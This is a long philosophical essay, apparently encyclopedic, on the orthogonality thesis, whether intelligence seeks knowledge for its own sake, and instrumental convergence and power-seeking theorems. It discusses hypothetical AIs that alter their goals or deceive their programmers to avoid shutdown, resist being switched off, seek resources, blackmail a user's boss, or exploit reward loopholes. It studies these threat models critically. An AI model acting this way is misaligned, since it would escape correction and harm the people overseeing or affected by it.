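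Whether an agent can keep a goal may also depend on its surroundings. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish the claim that intelligence can be combined with a goal in some environment from the claim that it can be in every environment. An agent that has to bargain with powerful rivals might have to give up a goal it could keep if it were alone.

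Yudkowsky also holds that an agent with an odd goal need not be more complicated, less efficient or more confused about itself than the task requires. Engineers might still find such an agent hard to build. Bostrom notes that people who knew how to make a machine superintelligent might not know how to give it the goal they had chosen.

A final claim is that the methods people actually use are likely to produce intelligent systems with alien or harmful goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an online essay, argues that advocates of work on AI risk tend to defend the claim that unfriendly AI is possible and then write as if they had shown that it is likely. We can infer little about the few minds that engineers will build from an argument about all possible minds. A well-behaved machine is also no evidence that a badly behaved one is impossible.

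### Bostrom's argument without Hume

Bostrom's main argument is that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal, just as the route planner could search for a route to any destination. One objection is that an intelligent agent would acquire beliefs about what is good, and these beliefs would give it new motives. The objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. But many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

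One answer is that an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh any motive its beliefs produce. A man may believe that he should stop drinking, feel some pull from that belief, and drink anyway. This answer works if beliefs about the good are one source of motivation among several, but not if they override every desire.

A mind might also be highly intelligent without having the motivating beliefs. It might predict weather, markets and other minds very well without forming any view about what is worth doing. Bostrom also suggests that designers might build a system that has nothing like human beliefs and desires but still pursues whatever goal they choose. This suggestion adds the least to the case for the thesis, because critics doubt that designers could choose such a system's goal freely.

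Bostrom's position is easier to defend because he defines intelligence narrowly. He can accept that a fully rational agent would recognise moral facts and act on them, provided that a mind could lack that kind of rationality and still be a superb planner. His argument makes such a mind plausible, but it does not show that one could exist at the highest levels of intelligence.

### From ideal agents to real ones

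Armstrong tries to show that any level of intelligence can serve any goal, beginning with AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised and no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. In theory, no agent is better at collecting reward (up to a finite constant). The method is the same whatever the reward is for, so ideal planning does not favour one reward over another.

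Yudkowsky notes that AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle, can have goals only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily give it a goal about how many diamonds exist. AIXI therefore shows that extreme intelligence can be combined with any reward signal, which is not quite the same as any goal.

Armstrong next asks which agents could exist in our universe. He imagines asking an impossibly powerful agent like AIXI to design a realistic agent that pursues some goal G. If the designer would succeed, the realistic agent is possible, even though its designer is not. Anyone who denies the thesis for G must say that the designer would fail, that no evolutionary pressure or training could produce an efficient agent with goal G, and that a human society would fail to design one even with huge resources and a million years to try. Armstrong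 argues that it also follows that a well-resourced society determined to achieve G itself could not do so. He thinks this runs counter to everything known about human nature.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point by imagining aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and they would still remember to grow food. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would need no more intelligence than these people. But paid workers keep their other final goals, so the example shows that such planning is possible but not that a mind could do it while caring only about paperclips.

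Armstrong argues that an intelligent agent could be made to pursue almost any goal, much as a gunman can make a hostage work hard at almost anything without changing how intelligent the hostage is. An engineer could build a machine with a clever planner that wants to survive and a simple module that measures progress towards a goal G. The module threatens to erase the planner if it makes too little progress. Armstrong counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and by that standard the whole machine has goal G. A critic who thinks a goal is something a mind cares about could answer that the planner cares only about survival.

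Armstrong's argument about machines that people could actually build starts from the range of human motives, which includes those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. If people can build an AI of human ability, he thinks they could probably give it any goal that a human has ever had. This might not hold for a superintelligent machine if making it more intelligent always changed its goals. Armstrong distinguishes the claim that all superintelligent machines people could build would converge on a few goals from the weaker claim that there are some large classes of goals they could not have.

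He thinks convergence is unlikely because builders who wanted some other goal would do everything they could to prevent it, and convergence would require all of them to fail. He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Someone could connect it to an ordinary agent with goal G, which would ask the oracle about each of its options and choose the best one. The pair would then pursue G with superhuman skill. A critic who denies this has to claim that nobody could build an oracle, even though any superintelligent agent must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

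Armstrong admits that his case is weaker against the claim that some goals are out of reach. Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, takes one version of this claim seriously, although Christiano does not think it is the most likely outcome. In this version, a powerful AI that retrains itself might be able to keep only goals about its own sensory data stable, because only those are easy enough to check. Goals that are good for people might then be among those it could not keep, so the orthogonality thesis being false would not necessarily be good news.

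### Widening the frame

Müller and Cannon argue that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They accept the orthogonality thesis for the narrow, instrumental sense, but doubt that a machine with only this kind of intelligence could threaten humanity. In an example they take from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, a computer with the goal of playing chess well realises that it would do better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, which requires it to think about more than chess.

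Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who works out how to follow an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is. They argue that if a machine can reconsider its situation as the general does, it should also be able to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. They imagine a greatly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about AI suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not that killing all humans has "negative utility". This limit on its thoughts looks arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

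The example of the general supports their argument less than they suggest. She may decide to lose a battle, but only to win the war, and she need not ask whether the war is worth winning. Considering a wider range of means, as she does, still falls within the narrow sense of intelligence.

Häggström answers the charge of arbitrariness by distinguishing the ability to consider a statement from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could consider the statement that killing humans has negative utility, just as it could consider the statement that the moon is made of green cheese. But if "negative utility" means winning fewer games, and killing humans would not affect how many games the program won, the statement about killing is false. A more intelligent program would then be less likely to accept it.

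This reply defines "utility" by the program's own goal, which someone who believes in objective value will not accept. Still, it explains why the limit need not be arbitrary. The program can think about ethics as easily as about electricity, but only thoughts about electricity help it win.

### Must reflection change a final goal?

Häggström agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goals and change them, as people do. He argues that it would rarely change them, though he does not claim to know how often it would reflect on them.

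Suppose a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible evaluates whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. Changing its goal would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the one it has. Yudkowsky makes the same point by imagining that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want people to die.

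The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips could not look beyond that goal. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips could not have been its final goal. Its real goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. By this reasoning, no mind could ever be said to reason its way out of a final goal, because any change would show that the goal had not been final. Häggström admits that the answer is a little circular, since it assumes that minds can have stable final goals.

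His argument does show that if a mind judges everything by one fixed standard, including changes to itself, reflection gives it no reason to abandon that standard. Such a mind seems coherent, so the argument supports the claim about logical possibility. But people do not judge everything by one fixed standard, and the argument does not show that intelligent minds usually do. Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they have little insight into their final goals, if they have final goals at all.

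Learning can also disrupt a goal in a way that this argument does not cover. Suppose a priest's final goal is to please Zeus, and he discovers that Zeus does not exist. He can't go on as before, and he can't work out from his old goal what to do instead. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* credits Jessica Taylor with the general point that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same.

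*The Obliqueness Thesis* notes that the standard theories of ideal agency leave an agent's preferences open, and Taylor does not conclude that all intelligent minds would come to want the same thing. If she is right on both points, an agent might need a special mechanism to keep an odd goal as its understanding of the world changed. That would count against Yudkowsky's claim about how easy such an agent is to create, but not against the claim that one is possible.

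### An agent that gains by changing its goal

Sometimes an agent's present goal gives it a reason to adopt a different one. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that cares only about paperclips and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires.

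Suppose the AI would make a million paperclips with its old goal if it stayed switched on, but has only a one in ten chance of staying on. It can then expect to make 100,000. With the new goal, it would make only half a million if it stayed on. But if its chance of staying on rose to nine in ten, it could expect to make 450,000, so switching to the new goal would be better by the standard of the old one.

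According to Miller and colleagues, an agent usually has reason to change its own utility function only when the change looks worthwhile by its old standard, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of its utility function. Miller and colleagues also describe a stranger case, in which a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies visibly changes itself to hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which is what its earlier self would have wanted.

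Miller and colleagues treat such cases as counterexamples to the orthogonality thesis, because a less intelligent agent might not see the advantage of changing its goal. They expect an agent much more powerful than everyone around it to keep its goal, and one with a few powerful neighbours to adjust it. An agent among many equal rivals, where any slight disadvantage meant death, might give up almost all of its goal. They acknowledge that this refutes only the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal in every environment.

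The examples also don't support the hope that intelligence leads to better goals. The AI adopts a goal because having it is useful, not because it has discovered that the goal is worthwhile. It would gain even more if it could deceive others into thinking it had adopted the goal.

### Would a very intelligent mind see what is good?

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. They can object to the orthogonality thesis by arguing that a very intelligent mind would discover these truths, and that discovering them would move it to act on them. Both premises are controversial, even among moral realists.

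The first premise has some support from everyday experience. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) rejects the realist's conclusion, but in his summary of the paper Dung explains its appeal. Intelligent people tend to reason better and know more, and this should hold for morality too. He mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong's list of scientists who did evil includes the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the physicist Philipp Lenard, who were both Nazis, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological experiments on prisoners. Neither set of examples is representative. All these scientists were human, so if intelligent people do tend to behave better, part of the reason might be feelings and an upbringing that a machine would lack.

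Bostrom replies to the first premise that an agent might be a perfect planner and still lack some faculty needed to grasp moral truths. This is plausible if grasping them depends on something like sympathy or the experience of pain. It is less plausible if people discover moral truths the way they discover mathematical ones, because a superb planner would have to be good at mathematics.

The second premise is a form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected. Yudkowsky points out that modern internalists usually claim only that when someone calls an action right, part of what she means is that it motivates her. The objection needs the stronger claim that what is right would motivate anyone who understood it. A paperclip maximiser might predict exactly what people would call right without making any moral judgement of its own, and the weaker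 claim does not imply that it would be motivated to do what is right.

A realist may answer that such a machine does not understand what "right" means. But if understanding "right" requires being motivated by it, the machine could lack that understanding and still predict and plan just as well. Moral knowledge might also motivate the machine, but weakly enough that the strong standing desire Bostrom describes could outweigh it. To refute the thesis, the realist has to show that no mind could become highly intelligent without acquiring moral knowledge, and that this knowledge would overcome every competing desire.

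Even if a superintelligent machine acted morally, people might not like the result. Häggström cites Bostrom's later discussion of what would follow if morality required maximizing pleasure. The machine would then have reason to replace human beings with whatever arrangement of matter produced the most pleasure.

### Heylighen and the frame problem

Heylighen accepts that separating intelligence from values is convenient in mathematical models, but argues that it is unrealistic for any intelligence that has to deal with the world. He bases this on the frame problem, the difficulty of identifying what is relevant without examining every possibility. No computer could examine them all. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have to consider about 4 × 10^88 sequences, and a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms.

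According to Heylighen, animals avoid this problem because their evolved values make food and danger stand out, while most of the background goes unnoticed. Large language models avoid it by learning from human writing how a text might plausibly continue. He argues that because the writers' values influenced what they wrote, the models absorb those values along with the writers' knowledge.

He imagines asking a language model to design a system to make as many paperclips as possible. It might propose new materials and better machinery, but he puts the probability that it would suggest using human flesh at zero. The model chooses each step because it is plausible in context, rather than searching through everything that could increase the number of paperclips.

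Heylighen is right that no mind can examine every possibility, but it does not follow that intelligence must come with human values. AlphaZero, which faces the enormous number of move sequences in his chess example, learned which moves to consider by being rewarded for winning. A poacher who wants to kill an elephant and a ranger who wants to protect it may notice the same footprints and broken branches. An agent needs some sense of what is relevant to its goal, but this does not determine what the goal is.

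He also argues that a machine devoted to paperclips could never list every possible obstacle, from hurricanes to nesting birds. That is a good objection to the idea of a perfect optimiser, but the orthogonality thesis does not require perfection. Companies pursue profit without listing everything that could go wrong. He further claims that forcing a language model to serve a single goal would make it less creative and therefore less intelligent. This is relevant to whether such an agent would be as capable as any other, but he infers it from the frame problem and reports no experiment testing it.

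In 2012, Bostrom expected that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Engineers can now train systems on human text to reproduce human judgements about a vast range of situations, without having to spell out those judgements themselves. If people build advanced AI this way, the claim that nearly any goal is possible is a poor guide to which goals are probable.

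However, human writing also contains the reasoning of swindlers, torturers and tyrants. The training texts include crime novels and histories, so it is hard to believe Heylighen's view that they are highly unlikely to include criminal plans. A model that can continue a murderer's monologue has learned about the murderer's values the same way it learned about everyone else's. A model can also predict what people would approve of without having their approval as a goal.

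Heylighen accepts that users can get around a model's safeguards and that a model might take unethical steps in trying to help, such as blackmailing a user's boss to save the user's job. He also recognises that systems trained with rewards can exploit loopholes in how the reward is defined. After a language model has learned from text, developers usually train it with rewards, so even if it begins with a human sense of what is plausible, this later training can change it.

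## Does intelligence seek knowledge or more intelligence for its own sake?

Even if intelligence can serve almost any goal, as the orthogonality thesis claims, being intelligent might also give a mind a further goal. A mind whose goal was to count grains of sand, for example, might also want to understand the world. Aristotle and Spinoza held similar views. Schopenhauer, by contrast, thought that the intellect normally serves the will, and many AI researchers expect agents to seek knowledge and intelligence mainly because both help them achieve their other goals.

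### Aristotle and Spinoza on the desire to understand

Aristotle begins his *Metaphysics* by claiming that all human beings naturally desire to know. His evidence is that people enjoy using their senses, especially sight, even when they don't plan to act on what they see. He also thinks that people took up philosophy out of wonder, after they had secured the necessities of life, and so were not looking for anything useful. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he concludes that the best life is one of contemplation, the active understanding of the highest truths. He argues that contemplation produces nothing beyond itself, so people who love it must love it for its own sake.

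These observations are good evidence that some people have knowledge as a final goal, but they do not show that the goal comes from intelligence. Humans also feel pleasure and boredom and spend a long childhood exploring, any of which could produce it. Aristotle says in the *Ethics* that thought alone moves nothing. His case for contemplation depends partly on the idea that a thing's good consists in performing its characteristic function well, and that for human beings this function is to reason. Someone can agree that understanding is what intellect does at its best without agreeing that intellect brings a desire to understand.

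Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677) argues that a mind, insofar as it reasons, seeks understanding for its own sake. The argument is based on the mind's essence rather than on what people enjoy. Spinoza claims that each thing's essence is its striving to persist in its own being, and that the essence of a mind, insofar as it reasons, is to understand clearly. He infers that such a mind strives only to understand and judges nothing useful except what helps it do so. He holds that the highest object of understanding is God, by which he means nature as a whole.

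Spinoza's argument is weakest where it moves from a mind preserving its understanding to a mind seeking more. A mind could preserve what it understands by thinking the same few clear thoughts forever, and the argument does not clearly show that it would try to learn anything else. Spinoza also denies that nature has purposes, so his "striving" is not a goal in the ordinary sense, and the claim that reason strives to understand may amount to little more than the claim that reasoning is understanding. If so, it would not follow that a brilliant sand-counter would leave the beach to study astronomy. Spinoza also limits his claim to the mind "in so far as it reasons", and people are moved by emotions too. He accepts that knowledge of good and evil can restrain an emotion only because it is itself an emotion, not merely because it is true, which is close to what Hume said sixty years later.

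### Schopenhauer's servant of the will

Arthur Schopenhauer reversed Spinoza's order in *The World as Will and Representation*, which he published in 1818 and expanded in 1844. He believed that the inner nature of everything is will, a blind striving with no final purpose, and that intellect is its tool. Animals need perception, he argued, because they have to find their food, whereas plants feed where they stand. He compared the will and the intellect to a strong blind man carrying a lame man who can see on his shoulders.

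Schopenhauer supports this view with everyday observations. For example, people adding up their accounts make more mistakes in their own favour than against themselves, without meaning to cheat. This is evidence that desires can bias reasoning, but it does not show that reasoning always serves a desire.

Schopenhauer allows exceptions. A person absorbed in a landscape or a painting may forget her own wants and simply see what is in front of her. Geniuses can do this for long periods because they have more intellect than their will needs. He describes an ordinary person as two-thirds will and one-third intellect, and a genius as the reverse. In saints and ascetics, insight into the suffering that willing brings can quiet the will altogether.

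His account of genius resembles the biological idea of a by-product, because an organ that developed for finding food is larger than that task requires, and the extra capacity is used for other things. Genius is difficult for his theory to explain, though, because if will moves everything, it is hard to say what moves a genius to paint. Even in these cases he does not give intellect an aim of its own, because he describes contemplation as a rest from wanting, not as satisfying a desire to know.

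### Is rational belief a means to an end?

Philosophers now argue about a narrower version of the question, about the norms of belief. Epistemic instrumentalists hold that evidence gives a person a reason to believe something only because true beliefs serve one of her goals, such as satisfying her curiosity or catching a train. If they are right, even the standards of good thinking come from the thinker's goals.

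Thomas Kelly argued against this view in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003). He says that many truths don't interest him, such as whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed. But if he came across strong evidence that Russell was, he would have a reason to believe it, even though the belief would serve none of his goals. Someone can have a reason to believe something even when the belief frustrates a goal. A woman who is looking forward to a film does not want to know how it ends, but if a friend blurts out the ending, she has every reason to believe him.

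Kelly's examples make it implausible for an instrumentalist to reply that everyone has a general goal of believing the truth, since the woman would rather not know the ending. Adam Leite gave a better reply in 2007. He distinguishes what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe, and argues that only the second depends on her goals. The evidence supports the friend's account of the ending, whatever anybody wants. Christopher Cowie argued in 2014 that only instrumentalism can explain why following the evidence is both usually useful and what people ought to do. Unless people ought to do it because it is useful, he argued, the match is a strange coincidence.

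Leite concedes a good deal, because his reply leaves a standard of support that does not depend on goals. But even if Kelly is right about everything, his norms apply to evidence a person already has and do not require her to look for more. Someone who never wonders which hand Russell wrote with has broken no rule of reason. Similarly, there are correct and incorrect ways to play chess, whatever a player hopes to gain, but they give nobody a desire to play. So independent standards for belief would not show that intellect has knowledge as a goal.

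### A machine whose goal is knowledge

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau designed a theoretical agent that does have this goal. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), he kept the learning and planning of AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-maximiser, and replaced the reward with a measure of how much the agent has learned. One version of its utility function is:

u(h) = −log₂ ξ(h)

Here *h* is everything the agent has done and observed, and ξ(h) is the probability its original beliefs gave to those observations, given its actions. In a world without chance, each hypothesis predicts a single result for each experiment, so an improbable history has eliminated many hypotheses. Suppose the agent has four equally likely hypotheses about a machine with two switches. Two predict that the left switch will turn on a light, two predict that it will not, and all four predict that the right switch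 will make a beep. Pressing the left switch will eliminate half the hypotheses whatever happens, which gives the agent one bit of information. It would learn nothing from the right switch, so it presses the left.

This version goes wrong when there is real chance. Each toss of a fair coin halves the probability of the agent's history, so the agent would earn a bit per toss and might toss coins for ever without learning anything. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter solved the problem in 2013 by measuring how far the agent's beliefs change:

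u(h) = Σ w(ν | h) × log₂ [w(ν | h) / w(ν)], summed over every hypothesis ν

The weight w(ν) is how probable the agent thought hypothesis ν at the start, and w(ν | h) is how probable it thinks ν now. Tossing a coin that it knows to be fair changes no weights and earns nothing. If it thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, tails would prove the coin fair and earn one bit, while heads would make two-headed slightly more probable and earn about 0.08 bits. Since tails has a probability of one in four, the agent expects to earn about 0.31 bits from the first toss.

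Ring and Orseau (2011) compared a knowledge-seeking agent with a reward-maximiser in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a device that lets an agent replace what it senses with anything it chooses. The reward-maximiser would use the device to show itself the highest possible reward, but the knowledge-seeker would have no use for it, because it could learn nothing from signals it had made itself.

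Orseau's work shows that knowledge can be a coherent final goal for a machine, and that a designer could give it that goal as easily as another, at least on paper. It doesn't show that intelligence has a natural aim. Any agent that learns by updating the weights of hypotheses already has everything it needs to calculate its information gain, whereas a reward has to come from somewhere else. But an agent that can calculate its information gain need not try to increase it. If someone put a minus sign in front of Orseau's formula, the same planner would avoid learning as skilfully as it had sought it, and would press the right switch because it knew what would happen.

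The agent also lacks much of what people mean by a love of understanding. Like AIXI, it has unlimited computing power, so it already knows every consequence of its hypotheses and has nothing to gain from proving a theorem. It values a fact about a speck of dust as highly as a fact about the origin of life if both shift its beliefs by the same amount. Nothing in its utility function stops it from performing painful experiments on people.

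### Curiosity that serves fitness

Humans and many other animals explore without an immediate purpose. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto simulated how a motive to explore this way might evolve. They separated an agent's fitness from the internal reward it learns from. They then let agents learn by trial and error with many different internal rewards and compared the agents' fitness at the end of their lives.

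In one simulation, an agent lived on a small grid with two boxes, and its fitness was the amount it ate. In one condition, the boxes held no food during the first half of its life, so an agent rewarded only for eating had nothing to learn from then. The most successful agents also got an internal reward for opening boxes. They practised opening them before the food arrived and ate more once it did. In another simulation, agents could eat only when they were not thirsty. Fitness depended only on hunger, but the most successful agents were also rewarded for drinking.

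The simulated agent treats opening a box as a goal in itself, because its learning process has no access to fitness. The outer optimiser, the researchers' search over rewards, keeps the reward for opening boxes because agents that open them eat more. Curiosity can therefore be a final goal for an animal even if it evolved because it served other goals, as with the liking for sweetness. The researchers chose which rewards to try, so the simulations show only that curiosity could have evolved this way.

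They also suggest that curiosity is useful because intelligence is limited. An agent that could work out in advance that food was coming would practise opening the boxes as much as was worthwhile, without having to enjoy it. If the boxes had contained something harmful, the same search would probably have produced agents that disliked opening them.

### Why most goals make intelligence useful

An agent without any curiosity might still pursue knowledge and greater intelligence as means to other goals. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources, unless someone explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that is hard to resist, and people file tax returns without feeling one. He claims instead, in his instrumental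 convergence thesis, that some things would be useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Agents with entirely different goals can have the same reason to become more intelligent. Suppose an agent produces 10 units a year of whatever it wants, such as paperclips, poems or cured patients, and has ten years to work. If it starts at once, it produces 100 units. If it spends the first two years doubling its ability and producing nothing, it then produces 20 units a year for eight years, for a total of 160. The calculation is the same whatever the units are.

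Whether an agent benefits from becoming more intelligent depends on how long it has. With only two years, it would produce 20 units if it worked and none if it spent the time improving itself. With four years, either plan would yield 40 units. An agent with little time left, or a strong preference for results now, may therefore have no use for greater intelligence.

Information is useful for similar reasons. In standard models, its value is how much better an agent can expect to do with it than without it, if the agent chooses well in both cases. Suppose a sand-counter can visit one of two beaches and knows that one has 10 million grains and the other 4 million, but not which is which. It can expect to count 7 million grains if it chooses blindly and 10 million if it has a map, so the map is worth 3 million grains. If it were going to visit both beaches anyway, the map would be worth nothing.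 In these models the value of information is never negative, but as Bostrom notes, they assume that knowledge has no value in itself and that other agents cannot see what the agent knows.

Bostrom lists several reasons why an agent might prefer to know less or be less intelligent. Learning takes time and effort, and an agent with access to reliable experts may not need to do it. An agent could also want ignorance for its own sake, or need it to make a commitment believable. A clever bookmaker could exploit an agent's inconsistent beliefs through a series of bets that is certain to lose the agent money, but an agent that never bets has little reason to remove them. Intelligence can also stop being useful, as it does for the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its brain.

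Bostrom thinks an agent has the strongest reason to become more intelligent if its goals are nearly unlimited and it could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it wished. For other agents, the strength of the reason depends on what they would have to give up and what they would do with the extra ability.

### Nick Land's case for intelligence as the real goal

The British philosopher Nick Land draws a much more radical conclusion from Omohundro's list. In *Against Orthogonality*, a 2013 blog post, he claims that the shared drives are the only real final goals. He says nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating an instrumental one, and argues that an intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will outcompete any intelligence devoted to something else. In his view, the pursuit of greater intelligence includes all the other drives, so intelligence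 aims at its own growth, and a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips is a fantasy.

Being useful for every goal does not make intelligence a final goal. Money helps with most things that people want, which is why most people want it for the sake of something else. Greater intelligence would be useless to an agent that had no other goal.

The earlier arithmetic shows how to tell the two kinds of goal apart. Suppose the agent can keep doubling its ability every two years. One doubling gives 160 units, two give 240, and three or four both give 320. A fifth would take up the last two years, leaving no time to produce anything. An agent that wants intelligence as a means would therefore stop after the third or fourth doubling and spend the remaining time working, while one that wants intelligence for its own sake would double a fifth time. Both behave identically for the first six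 years, so an observer who saw only those years could easily conclude that both had intelligence as their final goal.

Land's historical claim is partly true, since means can become ends. Misers come to love money for itself, and the simulated agents found opening empty boxes rewarding. But the same process turned warmth, sweetness and sex into final goals, so it does not single out intelligence. The sea squirt gives up part of its brain, even though its ancestors were subject to natural selection as much as ours were.

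His argument from competition is stronger. In a long contest where the most intelligent agents always win, an agent that stops to make paperclips will fall behind. But a patient paperclip-maximiser can foresee this and put off making paperclips until it has won. Until then, it would invest in intelligence as heavily as its rivals and could still want only paperclips. Constant competition might eventually eliminate any agent that ever stops investing. If so, Land would be right about which agents survive, but their survival would result from selection in a particular kind of environment and wouldn't show what intelligence aims at.

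### What the theorem about power proves

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to replace such informal arguments with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their model before criticising it. An agent moves through a finite number of states, each of which has a reward, and always acts in the best possible way. The discount rate γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, says how much a reward loses when it comes a step later. The agent's power in state *s* is:

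Power(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward the agent can get from *s* by acting optimally, and R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power concerns the future. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent turns out to have.

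The theorems compare states by the futures they make available. Suppose an agent can either shut down for ever or enter a room with two cells, where it can stay in one cell or move to the other. Staying in one cell for ever is the same pattern as staying shut down for ever, with the labels changed, so the room offers everything that shutdown offers. The room also lets the agent use both cells. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two cells. The 3 goes to shutdown in two of them and to a cell in the other four, so a sufficiently patient agent enters the room in four cases out of six.

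Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If one state's possible futures include a relabelled copy of another's, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards give the first state more power than the second as give it less. When two actions lead to regions the agent could not otherwise reach, and one region contains such a copy of the other, at least as many rearrangements favour entering the larger region as the smaller. Since designers often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, most rearrangements favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

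The theorem is little help in deciding whether an agent would want to become more intelligent, because it assumes that the agent already chooses perfectly. Better reasoning could not improve such an agent's choices. An upgrade would count as power only if it let the agent reach new states, as a faster processor might. The theorem supports a tendency to keep options open, but we need a further argument to show that becoming more intelligent is usually the way to do that.

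### From what helps to what an agent will do

Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that some things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. The argument that AI may permanently disempower humanity depends on a still stronger claim, that these agents would pursue those things far enough to cause that catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

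Defenders can answer that the agents they worry about lack these other values. In an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone on earth tumours to test treatments. Thorstad accepts that designers will make mistakes, but points out that most mistakes are small. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goal without being dangerous. He put Russell's case to the language model GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model recognised the moral objection, but it is weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do when nobody had asked for its opinion.

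Bostrom doubts that a modest goal would make a machine safe. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking that there really were 32. Each check would bring a smaller benefit than the last, but if the agent had nothing better to do and could get resources without giving anything up, it would keep acquiring more of them to run further checks. It would have little reason to do this if it had to give something up to get resources, or if it stopped when it was sure enough.

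### Does counting goals predict anything?

Thorstad's main objection to the theorem is that we cannot predict what any agent will do by counting rearranged rewards. In one of his examples, an agent values being shut down at 3 and no other state at more than 2, so it shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with the value of a state in a nearby room produces an agent that enters the room, but the original agent still acts on its own values. A defender of the theorem might reply that the agent was lucky to have those values, because a small change in its design would probably have made it resist shutdown. This reply assumes that design mistakes change rewards at random, whereas training changes a system in particular directions.

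Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how someone divides the possibilities into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour entering it. Telling the machine about Dreamland would then be enough to make it safe. Defenders can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same and treat them as one. That seems right, but then the number of available states matters less than whether the agent cares about the differences between them, which depends on its goal.

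In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow drops Turner's model and asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards improving itself or acquiring resources. The agent is as likely to desire a world in which it becomes more intelligent as one in which it stays the same. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer other agents to deal with.

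Defenders of convergence have a good answer to the part about self-improvement. People build machines for tasks such as designing drugs or running factories, and intelligence and resources help with nearly all of these. The arithmetic of doubling one's ability applies to these goals, and it doesn't matter that it fails for desires nobody would build into a machine. But this answer turns convergence into a claim about the goals people are likely to give machines, deliberately or by accident, and that claim doesn't follow from rationality alone.

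Turner himself came to a similar view. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, he argues that predicting a bad outcome requires saying how the AI will choose among plans. He disagrees with people who treat convergence as a fact about the space of possible plans that holds whatever the AI's mind is like. He adds that he is not arguing that powerful AI would be safe.

The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, though goal preservation is on the usual list of instrumental goals. They reason that instrumental rationality only requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to meet this requirement. This seems right about a person who loses interest in something.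 It is less convincing about Gandhi deciding whether to take a pill that would make him want to kill, because he still has his old goal when he decides.

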